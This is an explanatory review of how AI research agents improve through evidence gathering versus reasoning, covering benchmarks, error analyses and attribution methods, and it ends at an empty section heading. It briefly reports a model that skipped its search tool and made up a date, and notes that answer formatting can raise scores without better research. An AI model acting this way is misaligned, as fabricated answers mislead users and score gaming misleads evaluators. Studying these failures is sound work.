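# Information Gathering and Reasoning as Sources of Improvement in AI Research Agents

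## What a research agent does and what could make it better

A research agent is a language model that works on a question by alternating between reasoning and using tools, typically a search engine and a program that opens web pages. It reads what the tools return, decides what to do next, and eventually gives an answer or writes a report. Agents for scientific work may also run code or experiments. A research agent can improve in two broad ways, by finding better evidence or by drawing better conclusions from the evidence it has. The two are hard to tell apart because an agent has to reason to know what to look for.

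Before agents, systems mostly used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program runs one search and gives the results to a model, which writes an answer from them. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, explained why this falls short with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article doesn't mention where it was made. A searcher has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it and then look up the company, and nobody could write that second query from the question alone.

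The usual remedy is a loop, which *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) built from thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes for its own use, with no effect on the outside world. An action, such as a search, returns an observation. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) defines the loop formally. The agent keeps a history of the question and every earlier thought, action and observation. At each step, it uses this history to produce a new thought and action, which are added to the history along with the resulting observation. The run ends when the action is an answer or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or text. Because each step builds on the whole history, an early mistake can affect every later step.

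The best-known test of hard web search is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025 (InfoQ, *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, 2025). Human trainers wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025).

### One question through the loop

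Here is a question of roughly that kind, with invented people and places. *A schoolteacher published one book before 1900, a guide to the mosses of a single island. The botanist who wrote the preface later named a species after the schoolteacher. In which town is the botanist buried?* The teacher is Agnes Tull and the botanist is Henrik Vane, who died in Port Ansel but is buried in Lethbury.

The agent starts by reasoning about the clues. It cannot search for a grave without a name, so the book and the species are the sensible places to begin. The run can go wrong before any search. Suppose the model remembers from its training a better-known moss guide by Thomas Reddy, a clergyman who also taught in a school for a while. It mistakes Reddy for the author and puts his name into every later query. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in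 which an agent follows one of several plausible directions before it has gathered enough evidence to compare them, and its later searches tend to reinforce the choice.

Next the agent writes a query and sends it to the retriever, the search component that returns documents. Some retrievers match words, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. A query for an island moss guide with a preface by a botanist has a fair chance of finding the right document. Pasting in the whole question is riskier because its clues come from several documents, and "botanist who named a moss" fits too many people. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure an ineffective query. The term also covers repeatedly sending nearly the same query after it has returned nothing useful.

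The retriever returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). If the fourth snippet comes from a library catalogue and lists Tull's *Mosses of Sorrel Island*, "with a preface by H. Vane", the agent has the lead it needs. But it may overlook the snippet and write another query as if it had found nothing. Yu and colleagues call this observation neglect. They also describe agents that rely on snippets and never open the source. A snippet about Vane could easily break off after the words "died in Port Ansel", and such an agent would not see the rest.

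So the agent should open the page, but it may fail for reasons that have little to do with its reasoning, such as a dead link or a site that blocks automated visitors. Yu and colleagues classify these failures, along with malformed tool calls, as system-level errors, separate from errors of strategy or judgement. This keeps a broken link from counting as bad reasoning, but the separation isn't perfectly clean, because an agent that meets a dead link can choose whether to look for another copy or give up.

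Suppose the page opens and gives Vane's place of death. The family took the body home to the parish of Vane's wife, but the page doesn't name the town. The agent now has to revise its plan and find out where the wife's family lived. It might instead drift into ten searches about Vane's expeditions, which Yu and colleagues call a rabbit hole. If the agent is still following Reddy, this is a good moment to notice that the clues don't fit.

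Agents do not always notice when a guess is unsupported. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace a real run in which the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional, and the referee. The agent settled early on the final of the 2021 UK Championship. It then searched for facts about that match's referee, and eventually used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. Wang and colleagues argue that the harm starts when the agent commits to an unsupported claim and later steps treat it as settled. They don't count a wrong guess as an error in itself, because trying a candidate and dropping it is ordinary exploration.

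The agent's last step is to answer. It may stop too early, reading that Vane died in Port Ansel and giving that town without checking where the grave is. It may also do all the work and still answer wrongly. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) documents a run in which the search succeeded and the correct judgement appeared in the model's reasoning, but the final answer contradicted it. In another run from the same report, the model acknowledged that it was unsure of a date, decided not to use the search tool, and made one up.

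### Gathering, integration and search direction

Gathering means obtaining evidence by search, reading or experiment. Integration, also called reasoning coherence, means drawing conclusions that fit the evidence obtained and staying consistent with it throughout the run. In the moss question, the dead link is a failure of gathering. Overlooking the catalogue snippet and answering "Port Ansel" after reading that the grave is in Lethbury are failures of integration, because the agent already had the evidence.

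The evidence an agent finds may not state the answer directly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, gives the example of a question about how many publications an author has. The author's web page may list seven items without printing the number seven. An agent that opens the page has finished gathering, but it still has to count the items, which is integration.

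The usual measure of gathering is recall, the share of the documents needed for a question that the agent retrieved:

recall = needed documents retrieved ÷ all needed documents

If the moss question needs four documents (the catalogue entry, an article on the species, the page about Vane and a parish record) and the agent finds three, recall is 75%. That figure doesn't show which document is missing, which matters because the agent cannot establish the town without the parish record but might well manage without the article on the species. Chen and colleagues therefore mark two sets for each question: the documents that support its clues, and a smaller set that contains the final answer, at least implicitly. Researchers also use recall for a retriever tested alone on a single query, so it helps to check whether a given figure describes that or a whole run.

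Search direction, or deciding what to look for next, lies between gathering and integration. The agent does it by reasoning, but doing it well leads to better gathering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists three decisions that a search agent has to make: when to search, how to phrase or refine the query, and how to work the results into its reasoning. The first two are matters of search direction, and only the third is plainly integration.

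This overlap is the main reason the split is hard to measure simply. Liu and Zhu point out that agents using the same retriever can still differ in recall, and that the difference must then come from their queries. They also describe a run in which a reasoning failure could be mistaken for a search failure. The clues pointed to Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. One clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighbouring country, and the agent took this as a reason to look abroad. It settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away the remaining clues, and answered with a Himalayan bird. A better search engine might not have helped, since the agent was asking about the wrong country.

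Prior knowledge, which the model learned in training and can use without searching, is a further complication. Sometimes it supplies the answer, and sometimes it supplies a guess that the search then confirms. To distinguish these cases from real discovery, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traces whether the key information in each query first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For example, an agent that searches for "Henrik Vane grave" is following a lead if it found Vane's name in the library catalogue, but checking a guess if it recalled the name from memory. The query is the same either way, so a model with broader prior knowledge may look like a better searcher.

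### The source of errors and the source of gains

People who ask whether gathering or integration "matters more" may be asking either which component causes the mistakes an agent makes today or which one caused the improvement since an earlier system.

Researchers can study the source of errors in a single agent by examining its wrong answers. Liu and Zhu sort these into retrieval gaps, where the agent never found the decisive evidence, and utilization gaps, where it found the evidence but still answered incorrectly. Studying the source of gains requires comparing two systems, and the final score is not enough to identify it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, name four changes that could each raise a trained search agent's score: better queries, more accurate reasoning over the retrieved passages, better decisions about when to search and when to answer, and final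 answers in a form that the grading accepts. The last change might raise the score without making the agent better at research.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. An older and a newer agent each attempt the same 100 questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither is ever right without the decisive evidence.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found the decisive evidence | 50 | 90 |
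| Answered correctly | 40 | 72 |
| Wrong, evidence never found | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong, evidence found | 10 | 18 |

In 18 of its 28 errors, the newer agent had the evidence but failed to integrate it. However, its 32-point improvement over the older agent came entirely from finding the evidence more often, since both agents answer correctly in 80% of the cases where they have it. The current errors alone would therefore give a wrong idea of what drove the improvement.

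Under the same assumption, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = share of questions with evidence found × share of those answered correctly

That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the older agent and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the newer one. The formula also shows how much each agent would gain if either step were perfect. The older agent would gain 40 percentage points from perfect gathering and only 10 from perfect integration, while the newer agent would gain 8 from perfect gathering and 18 from perfect integration. Because the two shares multiply, improving one increases the gain from improving the other. The 40 extra questions with evidence produced 32 more correct answers, but would have produced 40 if the agents never misused what they found.

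The newer agent in this example may have found more evidence because it had a better retriever, or because it sent better queries to the same one. In the second case, the gain came from better reasoning about what to search for, although the table lists it under gathering. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to change one component while holding the others fixed.

Developers can use the split between gathering and integration to decide what to fix. Liu and Zhu warn that a wrong answer is easily mistaken for a failure to find the evidence, which leads developers to add or improve search even when the agent already had the decisive evidence and the mistake came later. Forecasters can use the split to judge which kinds of progress can continue. Projecting the 32-point gain forward would overestimate future gains from gathering, which can add at most 8 more points on these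 questions. Further gains would have to come mostly from integration, and this comparison is no guide to how fast integration can improve, because it did not improve between these two agents.

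## How the two contributions are measured

The product formula in the previous section assumed that an agent is never right without the decisive evidence. Real agents sometimes are, because they guess well or remember the answer from training. One more term allows for this:

A = h·u + (1 − h)·g

Here A is accuracy, h is the chance that the agent finds the decisive evidence, u is the chance that it answers correctly with that evidence, and g is the chance that it answers correctly without it. Roughly, h reflects gathering, u reflects integration, and g reflects prior knowledge and luck.

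The formula is true by definition for any agent and task. The hard part is estimating the three numbers and, when two agents differ in more than one of them, deciding how much of the difference to credit to each.

### Dividing a gain between gathering and integration

Take the simple case again, with g = 0. An agent improves from h = 0.5 and u = 0.6 to h = 0.8 and u = 0.8, so its accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.64. Combining the old value of one number with the new value of the other gives two further accuracies:

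| | Old integration (u = 0.6) | New integration (u = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Old gathering (h = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| New gathering (h = 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Better gathering alone adds 0.18 and better integration alone adds 0.10, for a sum of 0.28, but improving both adds 0.34. The remaining 0.06 is the interaction, the gain that appears only when both improve. On 100 questions, the improved agent finds the evidence for 30 more than before. With that evidence, the old agent would have answered 18 of the 30 correctly, and the improved agent answers 24. The six extra correct answers require both changes and account for the 0.06 interaction.

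The order in which the two improvements are added determines which one is credited with the 0.06 that depends on both. If better gathering is added first, it gets 0.18 and integration gets 0.16. If integration is added first, it gets 0.10 and gathering gets 0.24.

| Order of counting | Gathering | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering first | 0.18 (53%) | 0.16 (47%) |
| Integration first | 0.24 (71%) | 0.10 (29%) |
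| Average of the two | 0.21 (62%) | 0.13 (38%) |

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a joint effort. It is the amount a component adds, averaged over every order in which the components could be added. With two components, each one's value is its separate effect plus half the interaction. Chandradevan and colleagues use the same rule for four parts of a search agent, splitting each interaction equally among the parts involved.

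The equal split is a convention and doesn't always give the number a developer needs. A team that can buy a better search engine but can't change its model should expect 0.18 from the purchase. A team that already has the better search engine would gain 0.16 by improving integration. The Shapley value is useful for describing a gain after both changes have been made, when there is no reason to count one before the other.

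Prior knowledge also changes the shares. Suppose both agents answer correctly 20% of the time without the evidence. Finding the evidence then raises accuracy less, because they would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. Gathering alone adds 0.12 instead of 0.18, while the effect of integration alone and the interaction stay the same. The Shapley values become 0.15 and 0.13, and the share credited to gathering falls from 62% to 54%.

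### Labelling finished runs

The two end scores, 0.30 and 0.64, are not enough to work out any of this. Researchers also need the mixed cases, or at least separate estimates of h, u and g. They have several ways to get them:

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling runs | The finished runs | Nothing |
| Swapping the retriever | Model, questions and documents | The search component |
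| Oracle evidence | Model and questions | The correct documents replace search |
| Frozen evidence | The stored documents or search results | The model |
| Passing on evidence | One agent's finished search | The model that writes the answer |
| Closed-book test | Model and questions | The model loses its tools |
| Removing evidence | Model, questions and search tool | Some documents disappear |
| Sharing one run | Questions, retriever and both models | Which model writes which part |

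Labelling takes the least work, since it needs no new experiment. Researchers check whether each run retrieved the decisive evidence and whether its answer was correct, then use these labels to estimate all three numbers. Liu and Zhu compared their six agents on 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved a document containing the answer and others had not. The agents with such a document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

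In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a smaller contrast in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. These agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without support. The two studies used different agents, questions and definitions of evidence. Liu and Zhu relied on documents that human annotators had marked, while Shao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the search results were clear and sufficient. An estimate of u therefore depends on the definition of evidence as well as on the agent.

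The definition can also make the two kinds of error hard to separate. Liu and Zhu count a run as having the evidence once it has retrieved one answer-bearing document, even if it missed others. For one agent, gpt-oss-120b, 43% of the errors they labelled as utilization gaps came from runs that had found only some of the answer-bearing documents.

Labels also can't show what would happen after a repair. An agent that missed the evidence might have misread it even if it had found it. The questions on which agents do find the evidence are probably easier, so u estimated from those runs may be too optimistic for the rest.

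### Better search and perfect evidence

To measure the effect of better search, researchers swap the retriever and keep the model, questions and documents the same. When Chen and colleagues replaced a retriever that matches words with one that compares meanings, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. The new retriever caused the gain, since nothing else changed, but the gain may not have come entirely through h. Better results may also be easier to read, and they affect what the agent asks next. The swap measures the total effect of a retriever on one agent, and another agent may gain more or less.

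On the live web, changing the search service usually changes the documents too. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared four commercial services on questions about future events. Only one in five of the web addresses returned came from more than one service. The services also formatted their results differently and received different follow-up queries, so the comparison measures more than ranking quality.

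In an oracle test, researchers skip search and give the model the correct documents, which sets h to 1 and makes accuracy equal to u. This u tends to be higher than in a real run, because the documents arrive together, without the irrelevant results and mistaken guesses of a real search. The test also removes the need to decide where to search, so an agent that would have spent its run looking in the wrong country still gets the right documents. A large gain from oracle evidence therefore doesn't imply that a better search engine could deliver the same gain.

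The result is harder still to interpret if a different model reads the documents. Liu and Zhu gave them to GPT-4o, which answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while their six agents averaged 59.5% with ordinary search. It would be a mistake to treat the 28-point gap as the value of perfect search, because GPT-4o replaced the agents' reading as well as their searching. If u* is the accuracy of the substitute reader and g is again 0, the gap is:

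u* − h·u = (1 − h)·u + (u* − u)

The term (1 − h)·u is the agent's gain if it had perfect evidence but still did its own reading, and (u* − u) is the difference in accuracy between the substitute reader and the agent. For the improved agent in the worked example, a substitute reader with an accuracy of 0.9 gives a gap of 0.26, but only 0.16 of it comes from missing evidence.

For this reason, Liu and Zhu describe their result as a joint ceiling on retrieval and reading. That ceiling depends on which model does the reading. In Chen and colleagues' oracle tests on the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% and the open model Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%. An agent that reads better than the substitute reader could exceed the ceiling.

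### Giving different models the same evidence

The opposite experiment fixes the evidence and changes the model. Tao and colleagues did this for predictions such as an interest-rate decision or an album's first-week sales. Every two days, before the outcomes were known, they sent queries to the four search services and stored the results, collecting about 131,000 on 150 questions. After the events, each model read the stored results in order and gave a probability at each date. To compare the models, Tao and colleagues gave them all results from the same service, so differences in their scores came from how they used the evidence.

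Tao and colleagues had to store the search results before the events because later searches can reveal the outcome. They reran queries for 60 questions after the events, using filters that were supposed to exclude newer pages. Depending on the search service, the results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. One reason is that a page can change while keeping its old date, as when a website turns a match preview into a report of the result.

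This control prevents the experiment from measuring how well the models search. A separate language model wrote the queries, so a forecaster that could have written better ones gained no advantage. The choice of stored evidence may also matter. The ranking of the four models changed when Tao and colleagues switched from one service's results to another's, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

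Researchers can preserve search direction by freezing the document collection and letting each agent write its own queries, as in BrowseComp-Plus. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, offers agents a search service over a snapshot of material from before a cutoff date. In tests, the service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoffs. Ranking is harder to freeze than content, and the snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent only after the cutoff. This could give an agent a hint about what would later matter.

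Comparing runs with and without access to such a service raises another problem. Few runs in *OWE-Bench* used search under the standard instructions, so the comparison estimates the effect of offering search, which could be quite different from the effect of using it.

Another option is to have one agent search and another write the answer. Shao and colleagues gave several agents the complete runs of other agents and asked them for a final answer without further searching. The gain was largest for runs from an untrained model, which they call Base. Base scored 33.5 on its own, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. When a trained agent, Search-R1, answered from Base's runs, the score rose by 3.5 points, to about 37.

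Shao and colleagues suggest that Base gathers good evidence but uses it poorly. They may be right about how it uses evidence, but Search-R1 scored 39.3 with its own searches, so Base's evidence was probably weaker than Search-R1's. If all the scores refer to the same questions, 3.5 points of the 5.8-point difference between the agents came from writing better answers and about 2.3 from better gathering.

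That calculation counts integration first. Counting in the other order would require a score for Base answering from Search-R1's runs, which the published results don't include. The agent writing the answer also saw the other agent's reasoning, so it may have adopted that agent's conclusions or mistakes as well as using its documents.

### Taking evidence away

A closed-book test, in which the model answers without any tools, measures how many questions it can answer from prior knowledge. The score may be a poor estimate of g, because an agent that searches and finds nothing useful may behave differently from one that never searches. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models averaged 26.1% closed-book, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection that no longer contained any supporting documents. Both figures count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

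The models did worse with useless search results than with none, perhaps because misleading documents drew them away from answers they would otherwise have given. The score with useless results is probably closer to g for a searching agent, but it isn't exact, because an ordinary run that misses the decisive document will often find some of the supporting ones. A closed-book score also misses some of what prior knowledge contributes, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still remember a name that makes a good query.

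Researchers can also remove a single document and let the run continue without it. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) used this method to test whether a document's relevance predicts its causal value in a run of several steps. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. The passage doesn't help a model that reads it in isolation, but the agent needed the name for its next query.

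The experiment used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each document that the agent had read, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted it, kept everything before that point, and let the agent carry on. They then combined three measures of harm:

- how much worse the final answer became
- how much less of the needed evidence the next query found
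- how many extra turns the agent took

Relevance was measured separately by giving a model only the question and the document, and comparing its answer with its answer to the question alone.

Across 23,322 deletions, relevance and causal value were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 (1 means the two measures rank documents in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). About 36% of the documents helped the run without improving the isolated model's answer.

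The 36% figure adds little to what the correlation shows. Only 3.3% of documents improved the isolated model's answer at all, so nearly every document that helped the run was bound to look useless by that measure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and calculate that two unrelated measures would have given almost the same percentage. When they tried a different measure of relevance, based on the scores that search systems use to rank documents, the correlation was still close to zero, at −0.016, although this check covered only the 9,600 cases in which two scoring methods agreed.

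Noise may explain part of the result. Deleting any document can change what a small model does next, whatever the document contained. On average, the final answers were very slightly better after a deletion. Such random changes would hide a modest relation between relevance and causal value. All the runs also used one model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of four searches, so stronger agents may behave differently.

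The idea that documents help by supplying names has better support. Names that set the relevant documents apart from the irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could not confirm that the useful names came mainly from the documents that looked useless on their own.

This makes h harder to interpret. Finding the decisive document can depend on first finding one that isn't decisive. If the Hawaii agent never sees the passage about Lingle, it will probably miss the page about the party as well. Recall would count both documents as missing without showing that the first miss caused the second.

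### When better reasoning leads to better search

In the worked example, gathering accounted for 0.21 of the 0.34 gain, but the calculation doesn't show why h rose. If the retriever stayed the same and a better model wrote better queries, the model caused the entire gain, mostly through better searching. Statisticians call this mediation because the model affects accuracy through a third variable, the evidence it finds.

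Chen and colleagues, for example, kept the retriever the same and raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, from low to high. Accuracy rose from 13% to 35%, but recall, the share of the evidence the model found, also rose from 17% to 49%, and the average number of searches went from about 2 to 24.

Swapping the retriever measures how much a given model gains from a better search tool, while swapping the model measures the total gain from a better model, including both its searching and its use of what it finds. If both models are given the same frozen search results, the comparison measures only the gain from better use. A new model that does little better on frozen results may still be a much better research agent, because it may search better.

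Liu and Zhu estimated how much of the difference between agents comes from the evidence they find. Their six agents used the same retriever, but average recall for answer-bearing documents ranged from 52% to 79%. On the same questions, they measured each stronger agent's lead over the weakest before and after adjusting for recall. The adjustment removed 56–60% of the lead, so more than half of the stronger agents' advantage appears to come from finding more evidence.

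That estimate relies on a statistical adjustment rather than an experiment. A model that understands a question better may both find more evidence and reason better about it, so adjusting for recall may also remove some of the benefit of better reasoning. The adjustment also can't distinguish skill at writing queries from prior knowledge of what to look for.

A more direct test is to have an old and a new model share one run. Chandradevan and colleagues take a trained agent and the untrained model it started from, and divide a run into four parts: the reasoning, the choice between searching and answering, the query, and the final answer. Each model reads everything written so far and writes the parts assigned to it. The retriever responds to the query it receives, so an early change can affect the rest of the run. Testing all 16 assignments of parts to models gives every mixed case the Shapley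 calculation needs.

One set of runs also tested whether better queries help by bringing back better documents. These runs kept the passages that the trained agent had retrieved fixed, so that changing the query no longer changed the evidence. The credit for writing queries fell by 60–100%, which confirms that most of the effect of query writing had come through retrieval.

Even this method doesn't fully separate gathering from integration, because the reasoning part includes both planning the next search and drawing conclusions from the last one. Each model also has to continue text that it might never have written itself, so it may not perform as it would in its own run. Finally, the shares describe a gain over one starting model and become unstable when that gain is small. Chandradevan and colleagues report them only for gains of at least four percentage points.

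## Better search tools and perfect evidence

BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and told it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for others where o3's choices fell short. They kept a question only if a person could answer it fully from the documents. On average, a question has about six supporting documents, and about three of them contain the answer. Most of the other documents in the collection are distractors, pages that Google returned for parts of the questions.

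### Keyword and embedding retrieval

BM25, the standard keyword retriever, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. This works well for names and exact titles, but a search for "guide to mosses" can miss a book called *A Bryological Handbook*. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn each document and each query into a list of numbers, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match texts that share no words, though a single list of numbers may lose some details of a long document.

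Neither keyword search nor embedding search can replace the agent. When Chen and colleagues used each full BrowseComp question as the search query, the first five results contained 1.2% of the supporting documents with BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best embedding retriever they tested.

The retriever made a large difference once an agent was writing the queries. The table shows 2025 accuracies, in percent, for three of the models tested, with oracle evidence scores in the last column.

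| | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

The better retriever added 21 points for GPT-4.1, 14 for GPT-5 and 7 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 probably gained less than GPT-4.1 because it could partly make up for a poor retriever by searching more. With BM25, GPT-5 sent about 23 queries per question and found 62% of the supporting documents, while GPT-4.1 sent about 10 and found 16%. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, so a better retriever had few chances to help.

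The effects of model and retriever therefore overlap. Going from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with the embedding retriever adds 55.5 points. Changing the retriever adds 20.8 of those points if done before changing the model and 14.2 if done after, which gives Shapley values of 17.5 for the retriever and 38.0 for the model. The interaction is negative (−6.6 points), unlike in the previous section's worked example, because a persistent searcher and a good retriever can each find some of the same documents. The model's 38 points also include the effects of better queries and of prior knowledge, which matters here because GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions with no search.

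### What perfect evidence changes

GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points with the better retriever, but by only 10 with oracle evidence. Even the 10-point lead may overstate the difference in reading ability, because 50 of Qwen3-32B's errors, or 6% of the questions, occurred when the documents were too long to fit in its context window.

The product formula roughly divides the 25-point gap if we assume that each model reads as well during a search as it does with oracle evidence, and that it never answers correctly without the evidence. GPT-4.1 would then have found sufficient evidence for 35.4 ÷ 93.5 = 38% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B for 10.4 ÷ 83.3 = 12%, close to the 37% and 8% recall that Chen and colleagues measured. The Shapley values would be 22.5 points for gathering and 2.6 for integration, so searching would account for about 90% of the gap.

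The assumption about reading is generous, because a real search also returns irrelevant pages. The oracle test also supplied whole documents, while the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, or roughly 400 words. Some failures that look like poor searching therefore occurred because the agent never saw the relevant text. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening full documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B's score rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%, and it opened a document about once in every four questions.

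Both models had the same retriever and the same instruction to use it, but GPT-4.1 made nearly nine searches per question and Qwen3-32B made about one. The difference therefore came from how the models directed their searches, which is part of reasoning. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the open models could answer well enough when given the evidence, and that their main weakness was in alternating between reasoning and search.

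A better search engine alone would therefore not have closed the gap. This is still true of small agents. In *MetaRAG* (2026), the best agent with 7 billion parameters found 3.7% of the supporting documents with BM25 and answered 3.5% of the questions. *CAFE* (2026) reports that training another 7-billion-parameter agent raised its share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 4.4% to 7.7%.

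### Giving the retriever the agent's reasoning

A search agent usually writes out its reasoning before each query, but an ordinary retriever receives only the query. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an embedding retriever that receives both. In one of their examples, the agent was looking for a musician and searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". An ordinary retriever returned pages about video game studios. The agent's reasoning contained much more information, including that an earlier search had identified the musician's award as a Grammy and that the "euphoric" genre was probably progressive house.

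Off-the-shelf retrievers learn from ordinary queries, so the team also had to make training data. They ran an agent on questions with known answers and saved its reasoning and query at each search. A language model that knew the correct answer then ranked the candidate documents. The team used the top document as an example of what to retrieve and the bottom seven as examples of what to avoid. This produced 5,238 training examples.

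The main test used BrowseComp-Plus and Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model trained for research. The agent stayed the same while the retriever changed:

| Retriever | Accuracy | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 46.8% | 32.9 |
| Original embedding model | 48.7% | 59.9% | 31.0 |
| With the agent's reasoning, no new training | 55.5% | 66.1% | 29.2 |
| With new training, query only | 59.4% | 70.0% | 28.0 |
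| With both (AgentIR) | 66.3% | 78.9% | 25.9 |

For this agent, the gains from the two changes add up almost exactly, with 6.9 points from the reasoning and 10.7 from the training. For GLM-4.7, another open model, adding its reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.4 points with the untrained retriever but by 7.2 points with the trained one. The retriever apparently needed training to use that model's reasoning.

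A retriever trained on all the agent's earlier queries and reasoning reached 63.1%, less than one trained on the current step alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the current reasoning already repeats the useful findings and leaves out guesses the agent has dropped, while earlier steps bring those wrong guesses back into the search.

AgentIR also makes it harder to separate gathering from integration. Some of the gain from its retriever depends on the agent having drawn sound conclusions from earlier results, or having guessed the right genre from prior knowledge. A model that reasoned badly would give the same retriever worse input. But because the experiment changes only the retriever, the whole gain appears as a benefit of better search.

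### The newest scores

By November 2026, the best agents had nearly solved BrowseComp-Plus. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.9% for GPT-5.4 and 87.1% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5.4's score is higher than the 93.5% that GPT-4.1 reached with oracle evidence, though different models graded the two sets of answers.

CORE is a harness, the program that runs an agent's tool calls and controls what text the model gets back. It searches with AgentIR and takes the 300 best passages, which a second model reranks by comparing them with the query word by word. The agent receives a short snippet from each of the top ten and can request more of the surrounding text. CORE replaces repeated snippets with brief references to save space in the agent's context.

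Better search tools still help these newer models. Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with two other harnesses that searched the same AgentIR index. From the weakest harness to CORE, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 94.9% and its recall from 81.5% to 94.5%. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 87.1% and its recall from 71.5% to 83.2%. With CORE, GPT-5.4 leads by 8 points in accuracy and 11 in recall, which fits the earlier pattern. But without oracle scores for these models, the accuracy gap can't be divided between information gathering and reasoning, as it was for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B.

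CORE's benefit comes only partly from finding more documents. Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 62.6% with the first-stage search alone, 70.8% with reranking and snippets added, and 80.1% with the tools for managing context as well. Those tools save space and also help the agent read further in sources it has already found. CORE's particular design may matter less than these gains suggest, because OpenResearcher, a rival harness, reached 79.9% with the same agent.

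Scores are much lower on two related tests with larger collections. The table gives accuracy with CORE, followed by recall in brackets.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp-Wikipedia | BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,000 | 6 million | 553 million |
| Questions | 830 | 232 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (94.5%) | 51.3% (57.9%) | 68.4% (20.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% (83.2%) | 34.1% (39.0%) | 35.1% (9.8%) |

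ClimbMix is a general web collection that was not built for this benchmark. Recall on it is far below accuracy because many documents repeat the same facts, and an agent needs to find only some of those documents. Vuong and colleagues point out that, with GPT-5.4, CORE's advantage over OpenResearcher grows with the size of the collection, from 3.5 points to 8.6 and then 12.3. But the 12.3-point gap amounts to seven questions out of 57, and the three tests use different sets of questions.

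The original BrowseComp-Plus experiments tested the effect of collection size more cleanly by keeping the same questions and expanding the collection to 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever. With BM25, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of which words are rare. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a search is, but a near-perfect score on 100,000 documents doesn't mean that search is solved.

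### Better ranking and its limits

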